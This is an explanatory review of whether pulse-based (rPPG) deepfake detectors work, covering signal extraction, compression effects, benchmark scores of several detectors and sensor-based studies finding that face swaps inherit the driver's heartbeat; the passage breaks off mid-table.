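# Can heartbeat-based deepfake detectors survive generators optimized against them?

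## How a camera reads a pulse and how fake faces are made

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has generated or replaced a person's face. Some deepfake detectors use signs of a heartbeat. Each beat sends blood into the small vessels of the facial skin and changes the skin's colour very slightly, and an ordinary video camera records the change. Measuring this change is called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). A pulse-based detector uses an rPPG signal, or a map of such signals from many parts of the face, to classify the face as real or fake. The premise is that a synthetic face has no blood flow and so should lack the signal. It is an open question whether such detectors keep working once developers optimize generators, the programs that produce fake faces, against them.

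A heartbeat looked like a good test for three reasons. It has a physical cause, so a detector's verdict comes with an explanation that a human reviewer can follow. People cannot see it, so someone who judges a fake by eye will not notice that it is missing. Designers of generators also had no reason to reproduce it, because they trained their networks to match the look of a face, which the pulse barely affects. *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2025) puts the colour change at typically less than 1% of a pixel's intensity.

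In *FakeCatcher*, an early pulse-based detector, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) compared the heartbeat to the special mark on a genuine banknote, which counterfeiters cannot copy because they do not know how the mint makes it. They wrote that generators had "yet to" replicate the mark, a sensible caution because the process that produces the heartbeat signal is described in published research.

### From blood to heart rate

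Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs light more strongly than the surrounding tissue. When a heartbeat fills the skin's vessels with blood, less light returns to the camera, and the skin brightens again between beats. McDuff (2021), in *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs*, puts the clearest signal near a wavelength of 570 nanometres, where haemoglobin absorbs most. Light of roughly 500 to 600 nanometres also penetrates deep enough to reach the vessels, and it falls largely in the green channel of a red-green-blue camera. The simplest extractors (programs that turn face video into a pulse waveform) therefore use only the green channel. In 2008 Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson showed that a consumer camera and normal room light were enough to measure a pulse, and *An open-source remote heart rate imaging method with practical apparatus and algorithms* traces the popularity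 of rPPG to that result.

Not everyone accepted that changes in blood volume cause the signal. Moço, Stuijk and de Haan (2018) responded in *New insights into the origin of remote PPG signals* by simulating light in layered skin and comparing the results with measurements on a resting and a compressed finger pad. They concluded that remote systems do measure arterial blood. However, something other than blood might still produce a similar colour change in a video, which matters for deepfake detection.

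The signal is also very small. For example, if a camera records 256 levels of brightness per channel, a heartbeat changes the skin's green value by 0.3 levels, and each pixel has random noise of 2 levels, then the noise in a single pixel is almost seven times as large as the pulse. Averaging N pixels with independent noise divides the noise by the square root of N, so the mean of 10,000 skin pixels has noise of 2/100 = 0.02 levels, and the pulse is 15 times as large as that. The camera stores only whole levels, but the average can still change by fractions of a level because noise pushes different pixels over the rounding threshold in different frames. McDuff, Blackford and Estepp (2017), in *The Impact of Video Compression on Remote Cardiac Pulse Measurement*, similarly describe the pulse as a change that often lies below the noise of individual pixels and may appear only after averaging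 over a region.

Averaging helps only against noise that differs from pixel to pixel. When a lamp flickers or a head turns, large parts of the face change together, and the average retains the disturbance. The optical model in McDuff's survey makes the problem plain. With simplified letters, the colour that the camera records at time t is

C(t) = I(t) × (S(t) + D(t)) + N(t)

where I is the strength of the light, S the light that bounces off the surface of the skin, D the light that returns from inside it, and N the camera's noise. The pulse is a small addition to the steady skin colour inside D. A change in lighting multiplies everything, and movement alters both the lighting and the surface shine.

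Extractors deal with this by comparing colours. CHROM, one of the standard methods, first divides each channel by its own average over time, so that R, G and B all vary around 1. It then forms two mixtures and subtracts one from the other, as Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, set out:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

output = X − aY, with a = σ(X)/σ(Y)

Here σ is the standard deviation over the clip. If the light brightens by 10%, all three channels rise by 0.1, and so do X and Y. When such changes dominate, X and Y have nearly the same standard deviation, so a is close to 1 and the subtraction cancels the changes. A pulse changes the channels unequally. If it moves red, green and blue in the proportions 1, 3 and 2 (invented figures, but green is also strongest in real skin), X changes by −3 and Y by +1.5. Because these have opposite signs, the subtraction makes the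 pulse larger.

POS, short for "plane orthogonal to skin", does the same job by geometry. It treats the three normalized channel values as the coordinates of a point in space, where a change in brightness moves the point along one line. POS ignores movement along that line, measures movement in two directions at right angles to it, and combines the two measurements in a proportion set by their standard deviations. More recent extractors, such as RhythmFormer, are neural networks that learn to output a pulse waveform, but networks are not better in all conditions. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (Seibold et al., 2025) cites a 2021 comparison in which networks did better under constant light, while CHROM, POS and a similar formula-based method did better under changing light.

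The remaining steps turn the waveform into a heart rate. A filter keeps only the pulse band, about 0.7 to 4 Hz, or 42 to 240 beats per minute. A Fourier transform splits the filtered waveform into its component frequencies, and the extractor takes the frequency with the highest peak as the pulse. A peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats per minute. This basic method is old and well known. *Advanced signal-processing framework for remote photoplethysmography-based heart rate measurement* describes much the same sequence in work by Poh and colleagues from 2010.

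Longer clips give steadier readings. When Seibold and colleagues compared their extractor with a reference measurement, the differences had a standard deviation of 1.39 beats per minute for ten-second windows, 3.38 for eight seconds and 4.15 for five.

The last step returns a heart rate even when the extractor is pointed at a wall, because every waveform has a highest peak and the filter has removed everything outside the range of plausible heart rates. Seibold and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the spectrum of the background from the spectrum of the face. In one of their recordings, the background alone had a strong peak near 150 beats per minute.

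Researchers usually tell a clear peak from an accidental one by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power at the pulse frequency divided by the power at other frequencies. They state it in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so 0 dB means equal power and −10 dB means the pulse has a tenth of the power of the rest. Studies differ in which frequencies they count as pulse and which as noise, so their values are hard to compare. In the recordings of McDuff and colleagues, even the signal from a sensor clipped to the finger had an SNR of only −4.31 dB.

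A camera can also represent only frequencies below half its frame rate, the Nyquist limit, and faster changes show up falsely as slower ones. *Capturing the pulse*, a review of camera measurement at the neck, notes that a pulse of up to 4 Hz therefore needs more than 8 frames per second, which any normal video exceeds. At 25 frames per second the limit is 12.5 Hz, so ordinary video also records colour changes between 4 and 12.5 Hz, faster than any human heart rate. A detector that receives the unfiltered colour trace can learn from that range too, and may end up relying on flicker in the generated frames.

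### What compression, movement and light do to the signal

Video codecs save space by discarding detail that viewers will not notice, such as the slight colour changes caused by a pulse. A codec typically stores colour at a quarter of the resolution of brightness, rounds similar neighbouring pixels together and drops small differences between one frame and the next. The rounding is especially harmful to the pulse signal because it gives neighbouring pixels similar errors, which averaging the pixels no longer removes.

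McDuff and colleagues measured how much compression damages the pulse signal, using uncompressed recordings of 25 people and an electrocardiogram as the reference. Each person sat still for five minutes and, in another session, turned their head in a new direction every second. They then compressed the videos with x264, a common codec, at settings from 1 (barely compressed) to 51 (smallest file). Videos for ordinary viewing use about 18 to 28.

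| Compression setting | Still head: SNR | Still head: error (beats/min) | Moving head: SNR | Moving head: error (beats/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | −7.80 dB | 1.78 | −8.70 dB | 1.18 |
| 6 | −9.68 dB | 2.17 | −12.6 dB | 7.57 |
| 18 | −11.3 dB | 3.35 | −13.0 dB | 8.66 |
| 24 | −12.3 dB | 4.38 | −13.5 dB | 8.31 |
| 36 | −13.3 dB | 9.93 | −14.1 dB | 10.5 |

Movement didn't make the heart-rate reading less accurate in uncompressed video, and compression alone made it moderately less accurate at everyday settings, but the two together were much worse. One head turn per second is also hard for any filter to remove, because 1 Hz lies in the middle of the pulse band. Resting heart rates normally lie between 60 and 90 beats per minute, so a reading that is off by 10 beats is about as accurate as guessing 75 for everybody.

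*Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* (2020) reports more encouraging results. Compressing video with H.265, a newer format, cut the data rate from 26 to 0.26 megabits per second and reduced accuracy by only about 0.3 beats per minute. McDuff and colleagues also tested an H.265 codec, but their error exceeded 7 beats per minute at a setting of 12, with still heads. The two studies used different footage and different extraction methods. The 2020 system selects skin pixels before averaging, whereas McDuff and colleagues averaged whole frames, including the background. That probably explains part of the gap, though nobody has run both methods on both sets of videos. It seems safe to say that compression always reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on the extraction method.

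Lighting and skin tone also affect how well a camera reads a pulse. McDuff notes in his survey that manufacturers have tuned cameras for lighter skin. In photographs of people from several African and Caribbean countries, the pixel values of the face cluster near the dark end of the scale, where a camera can easily miss a small variation.

A real video can fail to show a readable pulse for reasons unrelated to forgery. A detector that treats a missing pulse as proof of a fake would more often wrongly flag people in compressed video calls, people who move and, quite possibly, people with dark skin.

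### What each kind of fake retains of real footage

Whether a fake can contain a heartbeat depends on how it was made. The three common types differ in how much real video they use.

A face swap places a new face in real footage, called the driver video. The fake reproduces the head motion and expression in that video and usually leaves everything outside the face region unchanged. The classic method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. For face swapping, the network has one encoder and two decoders, each trained to rebuild one person's face. To make the fake, the program encodes each frame of person A and rebuilds it with person B's decoder. The encoder receives a real face in every frame, and that face gets very slightly darker or lighter with each heartbeat. The code can carry this change into the fake along with the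 scene's lighting. A heartbeat that unintentionally gets into the fake this way is called an inherited pulse, and Seibold and colleagues report finding it in face swaps.

In reenactment, the maker animates a still photograph using the motion in a video of another person (the driver video). The skin colour comes from the photograph, which has no pulse because it shows a single instant. A generator that takes only the positions of facial points from the driver video has very little colour to copy, but one that processes whole driver frames through a network might carry some over. Older systems worked differently. Ciftci and colleagues describe Face2Face as reconstructing the target's face from an existing video and then altering its expression. Fakes of that sort may retain real skin colour from the target's footage.

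To make a talking face, a generator needs only a still image and a sound recording, from which it works out how the lips and head move. Because there is no driver video, there is no pulse to carry over into the fake. Harraq and Aldwairi think a pulse-based detector should work best on this type of fake, and for the reasons its designers intended. A talking face could contain a heartbeat only if someone added one or the generator had learned the pattern from the real videos in its training data.

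A detector's score on face swaps is therefore a poor predictor of its score on talking faces. A swap may contain a valid heartbeat that belongs to the wrong person, and a detector that checks only whether a pulse is present cannot catch such a swap.

### Three kinds of pressure on a detector

Studies usually rate a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more fake than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is easier to misread because it depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set. The Celeb-DF collection contains 590 real videos and 5,639 fakes, so a program that labels every video fake is right about 91% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5.

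AUC measures how well a detector performs on one set of fakes. How well that result carries over to other fakes depends on what their makers were trying to achieve.

Most deepfake makers have so far ignored the pulse. They wanted a convincing face, and any frame-to-frame changes in skin colour were a by-product. A high AUC on these fakes shows that the detector can measure some difference between real and fake videos, but that difference may not be a heartbeat, and the AUC doesn't indicate how hard it would be to remove.

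A fake can also have a pulse, either inherited from a driver video or added deliberately. *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (Speth et al., 2021) studies the deliberate kind. Someone who adds a pulse needs to know how rPPG works but doesn't need to know anything about a particular detector. Zhou and colleagues' system also adds a pulse deliberately. It is trained to produce videos from which an extractor recovers a requested heart rate, and the training involves no deepfake detector. A detector that keeps its AUC against fakes with a pulse may use finer features of blood flow that the added signal lacks, such as how the pulse varies across the face, or it may never have relied on the pulse.

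An adaptive attacker trains the generator against the detector itself. The detector scores each video the generator produces, and the training procedure adjusts the generator so that the next video scores as slightly more real. Over many rounds, this removes whatever the detector responds to, provided the generator can produce video without it. The attacker does not need to know what that feature is. A detector that actually relies on flicker between frames could therefore pass every test in which a pulse is added to fake videos, yet fail quickly against this attack. The attacker does need access to the detector or to a copy that behaves like it, so a company can make this training slower and more expensive by keeping its detector private and limiting the number of queries.

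## What pulse-based detectors score on benchmark datasets

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups built pulse-based detectors, and some reported accuracies well above 90%. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest because the fakes came from the generators of the time. Nearly all of these fakes were face swaps or altered expressions made from real video of a face. Tests in 2026 on talking faces, where pulse-based detectors should do best, gave lower scores.

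### FakeCatcher: comparing signals across the face

Ciftci and colleagues started with an easier task than detection. Given a real video and a fake version of it, they tried to tell which was real. They extracted six signals from each video, a green-channel signal and a CHROM signal for each cheek and the middle of the face. The same heartbeat drives the colour changes in all three areas of a real face, so the signals should share their strongest frequencies. They measured this with the cross power spectral density, which shows how strongly two signals vary together at each frequency. The real video had the more coherent signals in 99.39% of the test pairs from FaceForensics, an early public dataset, and in 83.55% of the pairs from their own collection of 142 videos from news sites and other online sources.

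A detector in use receives only one video and has no real version to compare it with. When Ciftci and colleagues tried to classify single videos by the same kind of coherence, accuracy fell to 68.93%. They then tested more than 70 combinations of signals and features and chose a set of 126 features, which measure, among other things, how strongly the face regions share a frequency, how regularly each signal repeats and how much it fluctuates. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, estimates how likely each short segment of the video is to be fake, and the program combines these estimates into a verdict. With segments of 128 frames, or about four seconds, it classified 81.54% of FaceForensics videos correctly. A version with 108 features reached 82.55%. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers compared many versions on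 test videos and reported the best.

The support vector machine mistook real videos for fakes more often than the reverse, because movement and uneven light disturbed the signals. Such disturbances often affect only part of a face. Ciftci and colleagues therefore divided the middle of the face into 32 small regions and arranged their CHROM signals as an image, with a row for each region and a column for each frame. They added another 32 rows for the signals' power spectra and trained a small image-classifying network on the result. This second design produced the scores for which FakeCatcher is known:

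| Test set | Type of fake | All videos correct | Real videos correct | Fakes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | Face swaps | 97.36% | 94.93% | 100% |
| FaceForensics | Altered expressions (Face2Face) | 96% | 94.24% | 97.75% |
| FaceForensics++ | Four generators | 94.65% | 88.25% | 96.25% |
| Celeb-DF | Face swaps | 91.50% | 76.40% | 99.41% |
| Own online collection | Mixed | 91.07% | 85.26% | 96.89% |

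On Celeb-DF, FakeCatcher wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the real videos. The three percentages in that row imply that about a third of the test videos were real, so a program that labelled everything fake would have scored about 66%. Light blurring hardly changed FakeCatcher's accuracy on Celeb-DF, but under the heaviest blur it fell to 65.44%, no better than labelling everything fake. The score on the online collection is less precise than it looks because the test portion was 40% of 142 videos, so a single video changes the result by almost two percentage points.

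Ciftci and colleagues also tested FakeCatcher on unfamiliar fakes by leaving each of the four FaceForensics++ generators out of training in turn and testing on its output. Accuracy was between 93.75% and 96.25% for three of the generators and 81.25% for the fourth, NeuralTextures. Results varied more when the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another. A detector trained on FaceForensics++ classified 86.48% of Celeb-DF videos correctly, but one trained on the older FaceForensics, which contains a single type of fake, classified only 67.61% of the online collection correctly. FakeCatcher had evidently learned something that several generators have in common, which could be a missing heartbeat or some other flaw.

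In a second paper in 2020, Ciftci and colleagues used pulse signals to identify which generator had made a fake. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), a survey of the field, lists this as a use of pulse signals beyond telling real from fake. The method relies on residuals, the traces that a generator leaves in the colour signals of the face. It is useful to investigators, but it complicates the original premise that fakes lack a heartbeat. If that were the only difference, the signals would look much the same whichever generator had produced the video. A classifier can identify the generator only if that generator adds a pattern of its own or distorts the pulse in a particular way.

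### Networks that learn where to look

*DeepRhythm* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2020) replaced hand-designed features with a neural network. The researchers expected a fake to disrupt the normal heart rhythm, but not necessarily remove it. Their program locates the face in every frame and removes the eyes and background. It then amplifies small colour changes over time, divides the face into blocks and averages each block's colour in each frame. The resulting map is much like FakeCatcher's, but with exaggerated colour changes.

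Some parts of the map are more reliable than others, since a turn of the head can spoil the signal at the edge of the face while the skin below the eyes stays in view. DeepRhythm therefore multiplies every entry by a block weight and a frame weight. The block weights combine a fixed preference for six blocks under and between the eyes with a preference that the network learns. The frame weights come from two further networks, one that tracks colour changes over time and one that checks each amplified frame separately for signs of forgery. An image classifier then uses the weighted map to label the video real or fake. Because one of these networks examines single frames, which cannot contain a rhythm, part of DeepRhythm's accuracy may come from detecting visible flaws in the fakes.

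*DeepFakesON-Phys* (Hernandez-Ortega, Tolosana and colleagues, 2020) lists DeepRhythm's accuracy as 100% on two types of FaceForensics++ fakes and 64.1% on DFDC Preview, a Facebook dataset with 1,131 real videos of 66 paid actors and 4,119 face swaps. Qi and colleagues had trained DeepRhythm only on FaceForensics++, so the 64.1% measures how well it transfers to an unfamiliar dataset.

Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues built their detector, DeepFakesON-Phys, from a network for measuring heart rate. The network has two branches. One receives the difference between neighbouring frames, scaled to reduce the effect of brightness, and the other uses the current frame to work out which parts of the face to focus on. After training the network to estimate heart rates, the researchers replaced its output layer with one that scores a face as real or fake. They then retrained only that layer and the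 one before it, so that the earlier layers would keep responding to the pulse.

*DeepFakesON-Phys*, by Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, reports an AUC of 0.999 on Celeb-DF and 0.982 on DFDC Preview, the best published results on both at the time. The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset, so their DFDC score isn't comparable with DeepRhythm's 64.1%. They also scored frames rather than whole videos, as Tolosana, Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note in slides with the same title. In the slides, they report frame accuracies of 98.7% and 94.4% and leave tests on unfamiliar types of fake to future work.

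Scoring by frame makes it doubtful that the network recognizes a heartbeat. At 72 beats per minute and 30 frames per second, one beat lasts 25 frames, so the difference between two neighbouring frames covers a twenty-fifth of a beat, which is too little to show a rhythm. Freezing the early layers doesn't remove this doubt, because layers that respond to tiny colour changes caused by blood will probably also respond to those caused by a generator, and the retrained layers can use whichever separates the training videos better.

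Boccignone and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2022. They extracted pulse signals from patches across the face and measured how complex the signals were and how well they agreed with one another. Their method does not need a heart rate, which an extractor would return even for a video of a wall. The reasons for its verdicts are also easier to inspect than those of a large network. However, a flickering lamp can make the patches agree without any blood flow, because it changes the colour of the whole face at once.

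### PulseGuard and talking faces

In *PulseGuard*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) tested their own detector on the talking faces in Celeb-DF++, an extension of Celeb-DF. The fakes come from seven generators, and the real videos show 59 celebrities. The detector uses RhythmFormer to extract pulse waveforms from windows of 160 frames (five or six seconds of video), and a small network classifies the waveforms. No celebrity in the test videos appears in the training videos.

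Harraq and Aldwairi reported an AUC of 0.806 for PulseGuard in July 2026. In November, they revised it to 0.826 for single windows and 0.842 for whole videos. At the threshold where both error rates are equal, PulseGuard wrongly flags about 25% of real windows and misses about 25% of fake ones. Its AUC was 0.754 on generators left out of training.

Harraq and Aldwairi also ran DeepFakesON-Phys on the same talking faces, and its AUC fell from 0.999 on face swaps to 0.576, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A detector that responded to a missing heartbeat should have done better on talking faces than on swaps. They first gave two reasons for the drop: the detector had trained only on swaps, and its face-finding software worked poorly on turned heads. Their later study, *Pulse or Provenance?*, ruled out the second reason, since the AUC was still only 0.548 with a different face finder.

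PulseGuard's results varied greatly by generator. In the July version, the AUC ranged from 0.985 for Real3D-Portrait to 0.690 for IP-LAP. In the revision, the same two generators had the highest and lowest AUCs, 0.937 and 0.617. According to the July version, generators such as Real3D-Portrait, EDTalk and SadTalker create pixels from scratch and so produce no coherent pulse, while FLOAT and EchoMimic move pixels of the original photograph around and accidentally create colour changes that look a little like a pulse. IP-LAP's signal was supposedly the closest to a real pulse, so similar that the detector could hardly tell them apart.

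This account has several weaknesses. The researchers assigned the July fakes to generators by their order in the dataset and could not check the assignment for individual videos. SadTalker also fits the first group poorly, because it renders head movement with motion fields, which specify how parts of an image should shift. The smooth, pulse-like waveform that the July version shows for IP-LAP may come partly from RhythmFormer, a network trained to output pulse waveforms.

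Training a detector only on IP-LAP fakes slightly improved its performance on them, with an AUC of 0.707 compared with 0.690 for the detector trained on all seven generators. In the July version, the researchers instead compared 0.707 with 0.806, the second detector's score across all seven generators. They concluded that the detector needs other fakes as a reference and fails without them, and called this the "strongest evidence" that IP-LAP is a special case. The comparison is unsuitable because the 0.806 score isn't for IP-LAP alone.

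In the November revision, Harraq and Aldwairi no longer treat the signal as evidence of a heartbeat. They report the scores as empirical baselines and say they have not established that the signal comes from the heart.

### Adding the lips

The follow-up *Complementary rPPG-Derived and Lip-Region Frequency Cues for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection* (Harraq and Aldwairi, September 2026) offers a simpler explanation for IP-LAP, based on the fact that the generator redraws the lower half of the face in an existing video. If the upper half remains real footage, an IP-LAP fake may well contain a real pulse. IP-LAP would then be an exception to the rule that talking-face fakes have no pulse to inherit.

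The follow-up combines PulseGuard's waveform with a second feature unrelated to blood flow. The program crops the mouth from a single frame and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns, where generators that redraw the mouth may leave slight irregularities. A small network then classifies the waveform and the mouth patterns together.

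Across all seven generators, the AUC was 0.824 for five seconds of the supposed pulse waveform, 0.827 for one still picture of the mouth and 0.891 for both together. The still picture was therefore about as informative as the waveform. The table shows the AUC for each generator, first with a detector trained on that generator's own fakes and then with one trained only on fakes from the other six.

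| Generator | Own fakes: pulse | Own fakes: lips | Own fakes: both | Other six: pulse | Other six: lips | Other six: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real3D-Portrait | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.736 | 0.815 | 0.893 |
| EDTalk | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.990 | 0.848 | 0.671 | 0.768 |
| SadTalker | 0.946 | 0.712 | 0.913 | 0.865 | 0.622 | 0.727 |
| AniTalker | 0.923 | 0.953 | 0.978 | 0.839 | 0.657 | 0.816 |
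| EchoMimic | 0.878 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.650 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
| FLOAT | 0.824 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| IP-LAP | 0.698 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.534 | 0.563 |

On unfamiliar generators, detectors averaged an AUC of 0.752 using the pulse, 0.729 using the lips and 0.798 using both. But on SadTalker, AniTalker and EDTalk, the combined detector did worse than the pulse alone, because the mouth patterns it had learned from other generators were misleading. Neither feature helped much against IP-LAP.

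A detector trained on fakes from Real3D-Portrait separates them from real videos almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.988, but one trained on the other six generators reaches only 0.736 on the same fakes. It seems more likely that the detector learns generator-specific patterns in how colours change over time than that it only detects a missing heartbeat, which should look similar in fakes from any generator.

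### What earns a high score

Researchers drew strong conclusions from the scores in the 2020 studies. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues wrote that their results "prove" that face-manipulation methods take no account of heart-related information. The developers of those methods probably didn't consider blood flow, but a high AUC doesn't prove it.

Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++ take their real videos from YouTube, and nobody measured the speakers' pulses during filming. Without those measurements, researchers can't confirm whether the real and fake videos differ in pulse. If an extractor returns 72 beats per minute for a real video, there is no chest or finger sensor reading to check it against. The fakes made from these videos also lack a reference reading, so a low pulse score could mean that the generator destroyed the pulse signal or that compression had already removed it from the original.

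FakeCatcher's design also left room for signals other than the pulse. Its filter keeps frequencies from 0.7 to 14 Hz, although the pulse band ends at about 4 Hz. Ciftci and colleagues chose this range deliberately and skipped some of the usual cleaning steps for heart-rate measurement, because part of the noise those steps remove helps to identify fakes. That is a reasonable way to build a detector, but its accuracy is then weak evidence that it detects heartbeats. Their support vector machine's accuracy on FaceForensics also fell from 82.55% with four-second segments to 68.42% with twenty-second ones, whereas heart-rate readings become steadier with longer clips. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra movement and lighting changes in longer segments, which is plausible, but it would also make sense if the useful differences were brief colour errors.

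Differences in how researchers handle real and fake videos can also raise a score. The real videos in PulseGuard's dataset run at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 24 or 25. If a program processes a 25-frame-per-second video as if it ran at 30, it measures a pulse of 72 beats per minute as 86, so a classifier could learn to recognize the frame rate. Harraq and Aldwairi also took windows from the whole length of each real video but only one window from each fake. They acknowledge that both differences may have contributed to their results.

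The most demanding tests in these benchmarks use fakes from generators left out of the detector's training data, but those generators were not designed to fool the detector. SadTalker, for example, was designed to make a convincing talking head. None of these benchmarks includes an adaptive attacker, or even a fake with a deliberately added pulse.

Ciftci and colleagues decided against running FakeCatcher on entire frames because the background contains no biological signal. They could have learned more about what their network used by testing it only on areas without skin, where high accuracy would have shown that it didn't need a heartbeat. Harraq and Aldwairi included this control in their November 2026 study.

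## Recordings with a measured pulse: whether fakes carry a heartbeat

To test whether a fake lacks a heartbeat, researchers need to know the heart rate of the people in the original footage. A few groups have therefore made deepfakes from recordings of people who wore a pulse sensor during filming. They found that face swaps often contain the heartbeat of the person in the driver video, though it is usually weaker than in the original.

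There were earlier hints of this. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) reports that the skin in deepfakes appeared to pulsate when small colour changes were amplified. But without a pulse reading from a sensor, nobody could tell whether this was a person's heartbeat or flicker at a similar rate.

### Eight people with a finger sensor

D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023), in *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection*, started from eight uncompressed webcam recordings totalling about nine minutes. The people in them sat a metre from the camera and wore a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures the pulse by shining light through a finger. The researchers swapped every face with every other, giving 56 combinations. They made a worse and a better version of each swap by stopping the network's training early or letting it finish. They saved every video, real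 or fake, both uncompressed and heavily compressed.

They then measured the SNR around the known heart rate. They counted power within 12 beats per minute of the sensor's reading, or of twice that reading, as pulse and all other power as noise. This test is stricter than looking for the highest peak, because a strong peak at the wrong heart rate lowers the score.

In uncompressed video, swapping the face reduced the SNR by an average of 2.2 dB with POS and 1.5 dB with the green channel alone. A 2 dB loss reduces the pulse's power relative to the noise by a little over a third. Some of the original heartbeat therefore remained, especially in swaps from fully trained networks. More may remain in those swaps because better networks reproduce their input more faithfully. If so, improving image quality could unintentionally strengthen the inherited pulse.

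Under heavy compression, the average gap between real and fake videos was 0.17 dB or less with either extractor, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap closed because compression damaged the pulse signal in the real videos, not because the fakes gained one. D'Amelio and colleagues used a compression setting of 30, somewhat beyond the usual range for viewing, and did not test lighter settings.

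The same group also ran two versions of a detector on these videos. The detector, a 2022 method by Boccignone and colleagues, compares pulse signals from patches of the face. One version used only frequencies from 0.75 to 4 Hz, essentially the pulse band, and the other used everything except those frequencies. The version without the pulse band was more accurate on uncompressed video, but the pulse-band version generally did better on compressed video.

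D'Amelio and colleagues suggest that face swapping leaves colour errors outside the pulse band, that compression smooths these errors away, and that the heartbeat survives compression well enough for the detector to use it. The first two claims are plausible, but the third is hard to reconcile with their measurements, in which real and fake videos had equally weak pulses after compression. Head movements and slow colour errors also fall within the pulse band, so a detector can benefit from that band without using a heartbeat.

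Another result suggests that the detector relied on something other than the heartbeat. On uncompressed video, it was most accurate with the green-channel signal, although POS recovered the pulse better. A detector that depended on the heartbeat should have been more accurate with POS. D'Amelio and colleagues caution that other bodily signals, such as breathing, may remain outside the pulse band, so this experiment doesn't rule out every physiological explanation.

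It is also unclear how general the reversal under compression is. Seibold and colleagues report that in the FakeCatcher experiments, frequencies of 4.68 to 15 Hz separated real from fake videos better than heartbeat frequencies did, even though the videos were largely compressed online video. The reversal may require very strong compression, or it may be specific to the one swapping program and one detector that D'Amelio and colleagues tested.

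### Twelve people in a studio

For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold and colleagues filmed 12 people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds in front of a white wall under even lighting. Each person made 10 to 20 recordings, in which they talked, read aloud or chatted with a supervisor. Some also wore an electrocardiogram and a pulse sensor. The researchers made 858 face swaps from this footage with autoencoders, training a separate network for each pair of people. They made another 32 with a tool that swaps faces in real time and comes with ready-made target faces.

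They then extracted a heart rate from each video and compared it with the sensor reading. For a fake, they used the sensor reading from the person in the driver video. The average error was 1.80 beats per minute for real videos, 1.85 for the autoencoder swaps and 3.24 for the real-time swaps. Guessing a typical resting heart rate for everyone would give much larger errors, so the fakes must have carried information about the driver's heart.

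The researchers also checked whether the heart rate in a fake rose and fell with the driver's. The median correlation was 0.55 for the autoencoder swaps and 0.89 for the real-time ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The autoencoder swaps had the lower correlation even though their error was smaller, which can happen when heart rate barely changes. If a seated person's heart rate stays between 64 and 66, readings that are off by one or two beats have a small error but can easily hide the rises and falls. The errors also cover only drivers who wore a sensor, while the correlation covers every swap because the researchers calculated it from the driver's video.

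The paper's SNR values conflict. The main text gives −1.97 dB for real videos and −3.35 dB for fakes, but the signal-quality table contains only positive values. The figures below come from that table because it covers all the datasets. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the extracted heart rate within a video, in beats per minute.

| Videos | SNR of originals | SNR of fakes | Fluctuation in originals | Fluctuation in fakes |
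|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio, autoencoder swaps | 5.6 dB | 3.6 dB | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Studio, real-time swaps | 8.9 dB | 7.8 dB | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| KoDF | 4.5 dB | 3.0 dB | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| FaceForensics++ actors, new swaps | 3.0 dB | 2.7 dB | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| FaceForensics++ actors, original fakes | 1.9 dB | 2.3 dB | 8.3 | 8.8 |

The lower rows are weaker evidence. KoDF is a public dataset of real and fake videos of 403 Korean people. Seibold and colleagues found a plausible heart rate in all the real KoDF videos they examined and in most of the fakes. But nobody measured these people's pulses, and the dataset doesn't identify the driver video for each fake. The paper nevertheless reports correlations above 0.4 between KoDF fakes and their drivers. These probably come from 45 extra fakes that the researchers made from KoDF videos.

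For the public FaceForensics++ fakes, the correlation with the driver ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. The fakes had a slightly higher SNR than the originals, which makes little sense if the signal is an inherited heartbeat. Seibold and colleagues acknowledge that some of the heart rates they extracted from public datasets are implausible, even though they picked the videos with the best signal. Without a sensor reading, these results can't show that older fakes contain a real heartbeat.

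The strongest evidence therefore comes from 12 people who sat almost still in good light, filmed at a far higher resolution than webcam calls use. All of the studio fakes were face swaps, so the results don't apply to talking faces, which have no driver video.

### A larger comparison with two kinds of fake

In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) used recordings of 81 people from two public collections made for pulse measurement. They created 594 face swaps and 594 motion transfers from 198 real videos. In motion transfer, one recording provides the person's face and skin, and an unrelated driver video provides the head movements and expressions. This resembles reenactment, but the source is a whole recording rather than a single photograph.

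Yang and colleagues compared the pulse in each fake with the sensor reading from the recording they had altered. For a face swap, that reading is the driver's pulse, while for motion transfer it is the pulse of the person whose skin appears in the video.

| Type of video | Heart-rate error (beats/min) | SNR | Correlation with sensor waveform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 | 2.31 dB | 0.753 |
| Face swap | 5.70 | 0.28 dB | 0.672 |
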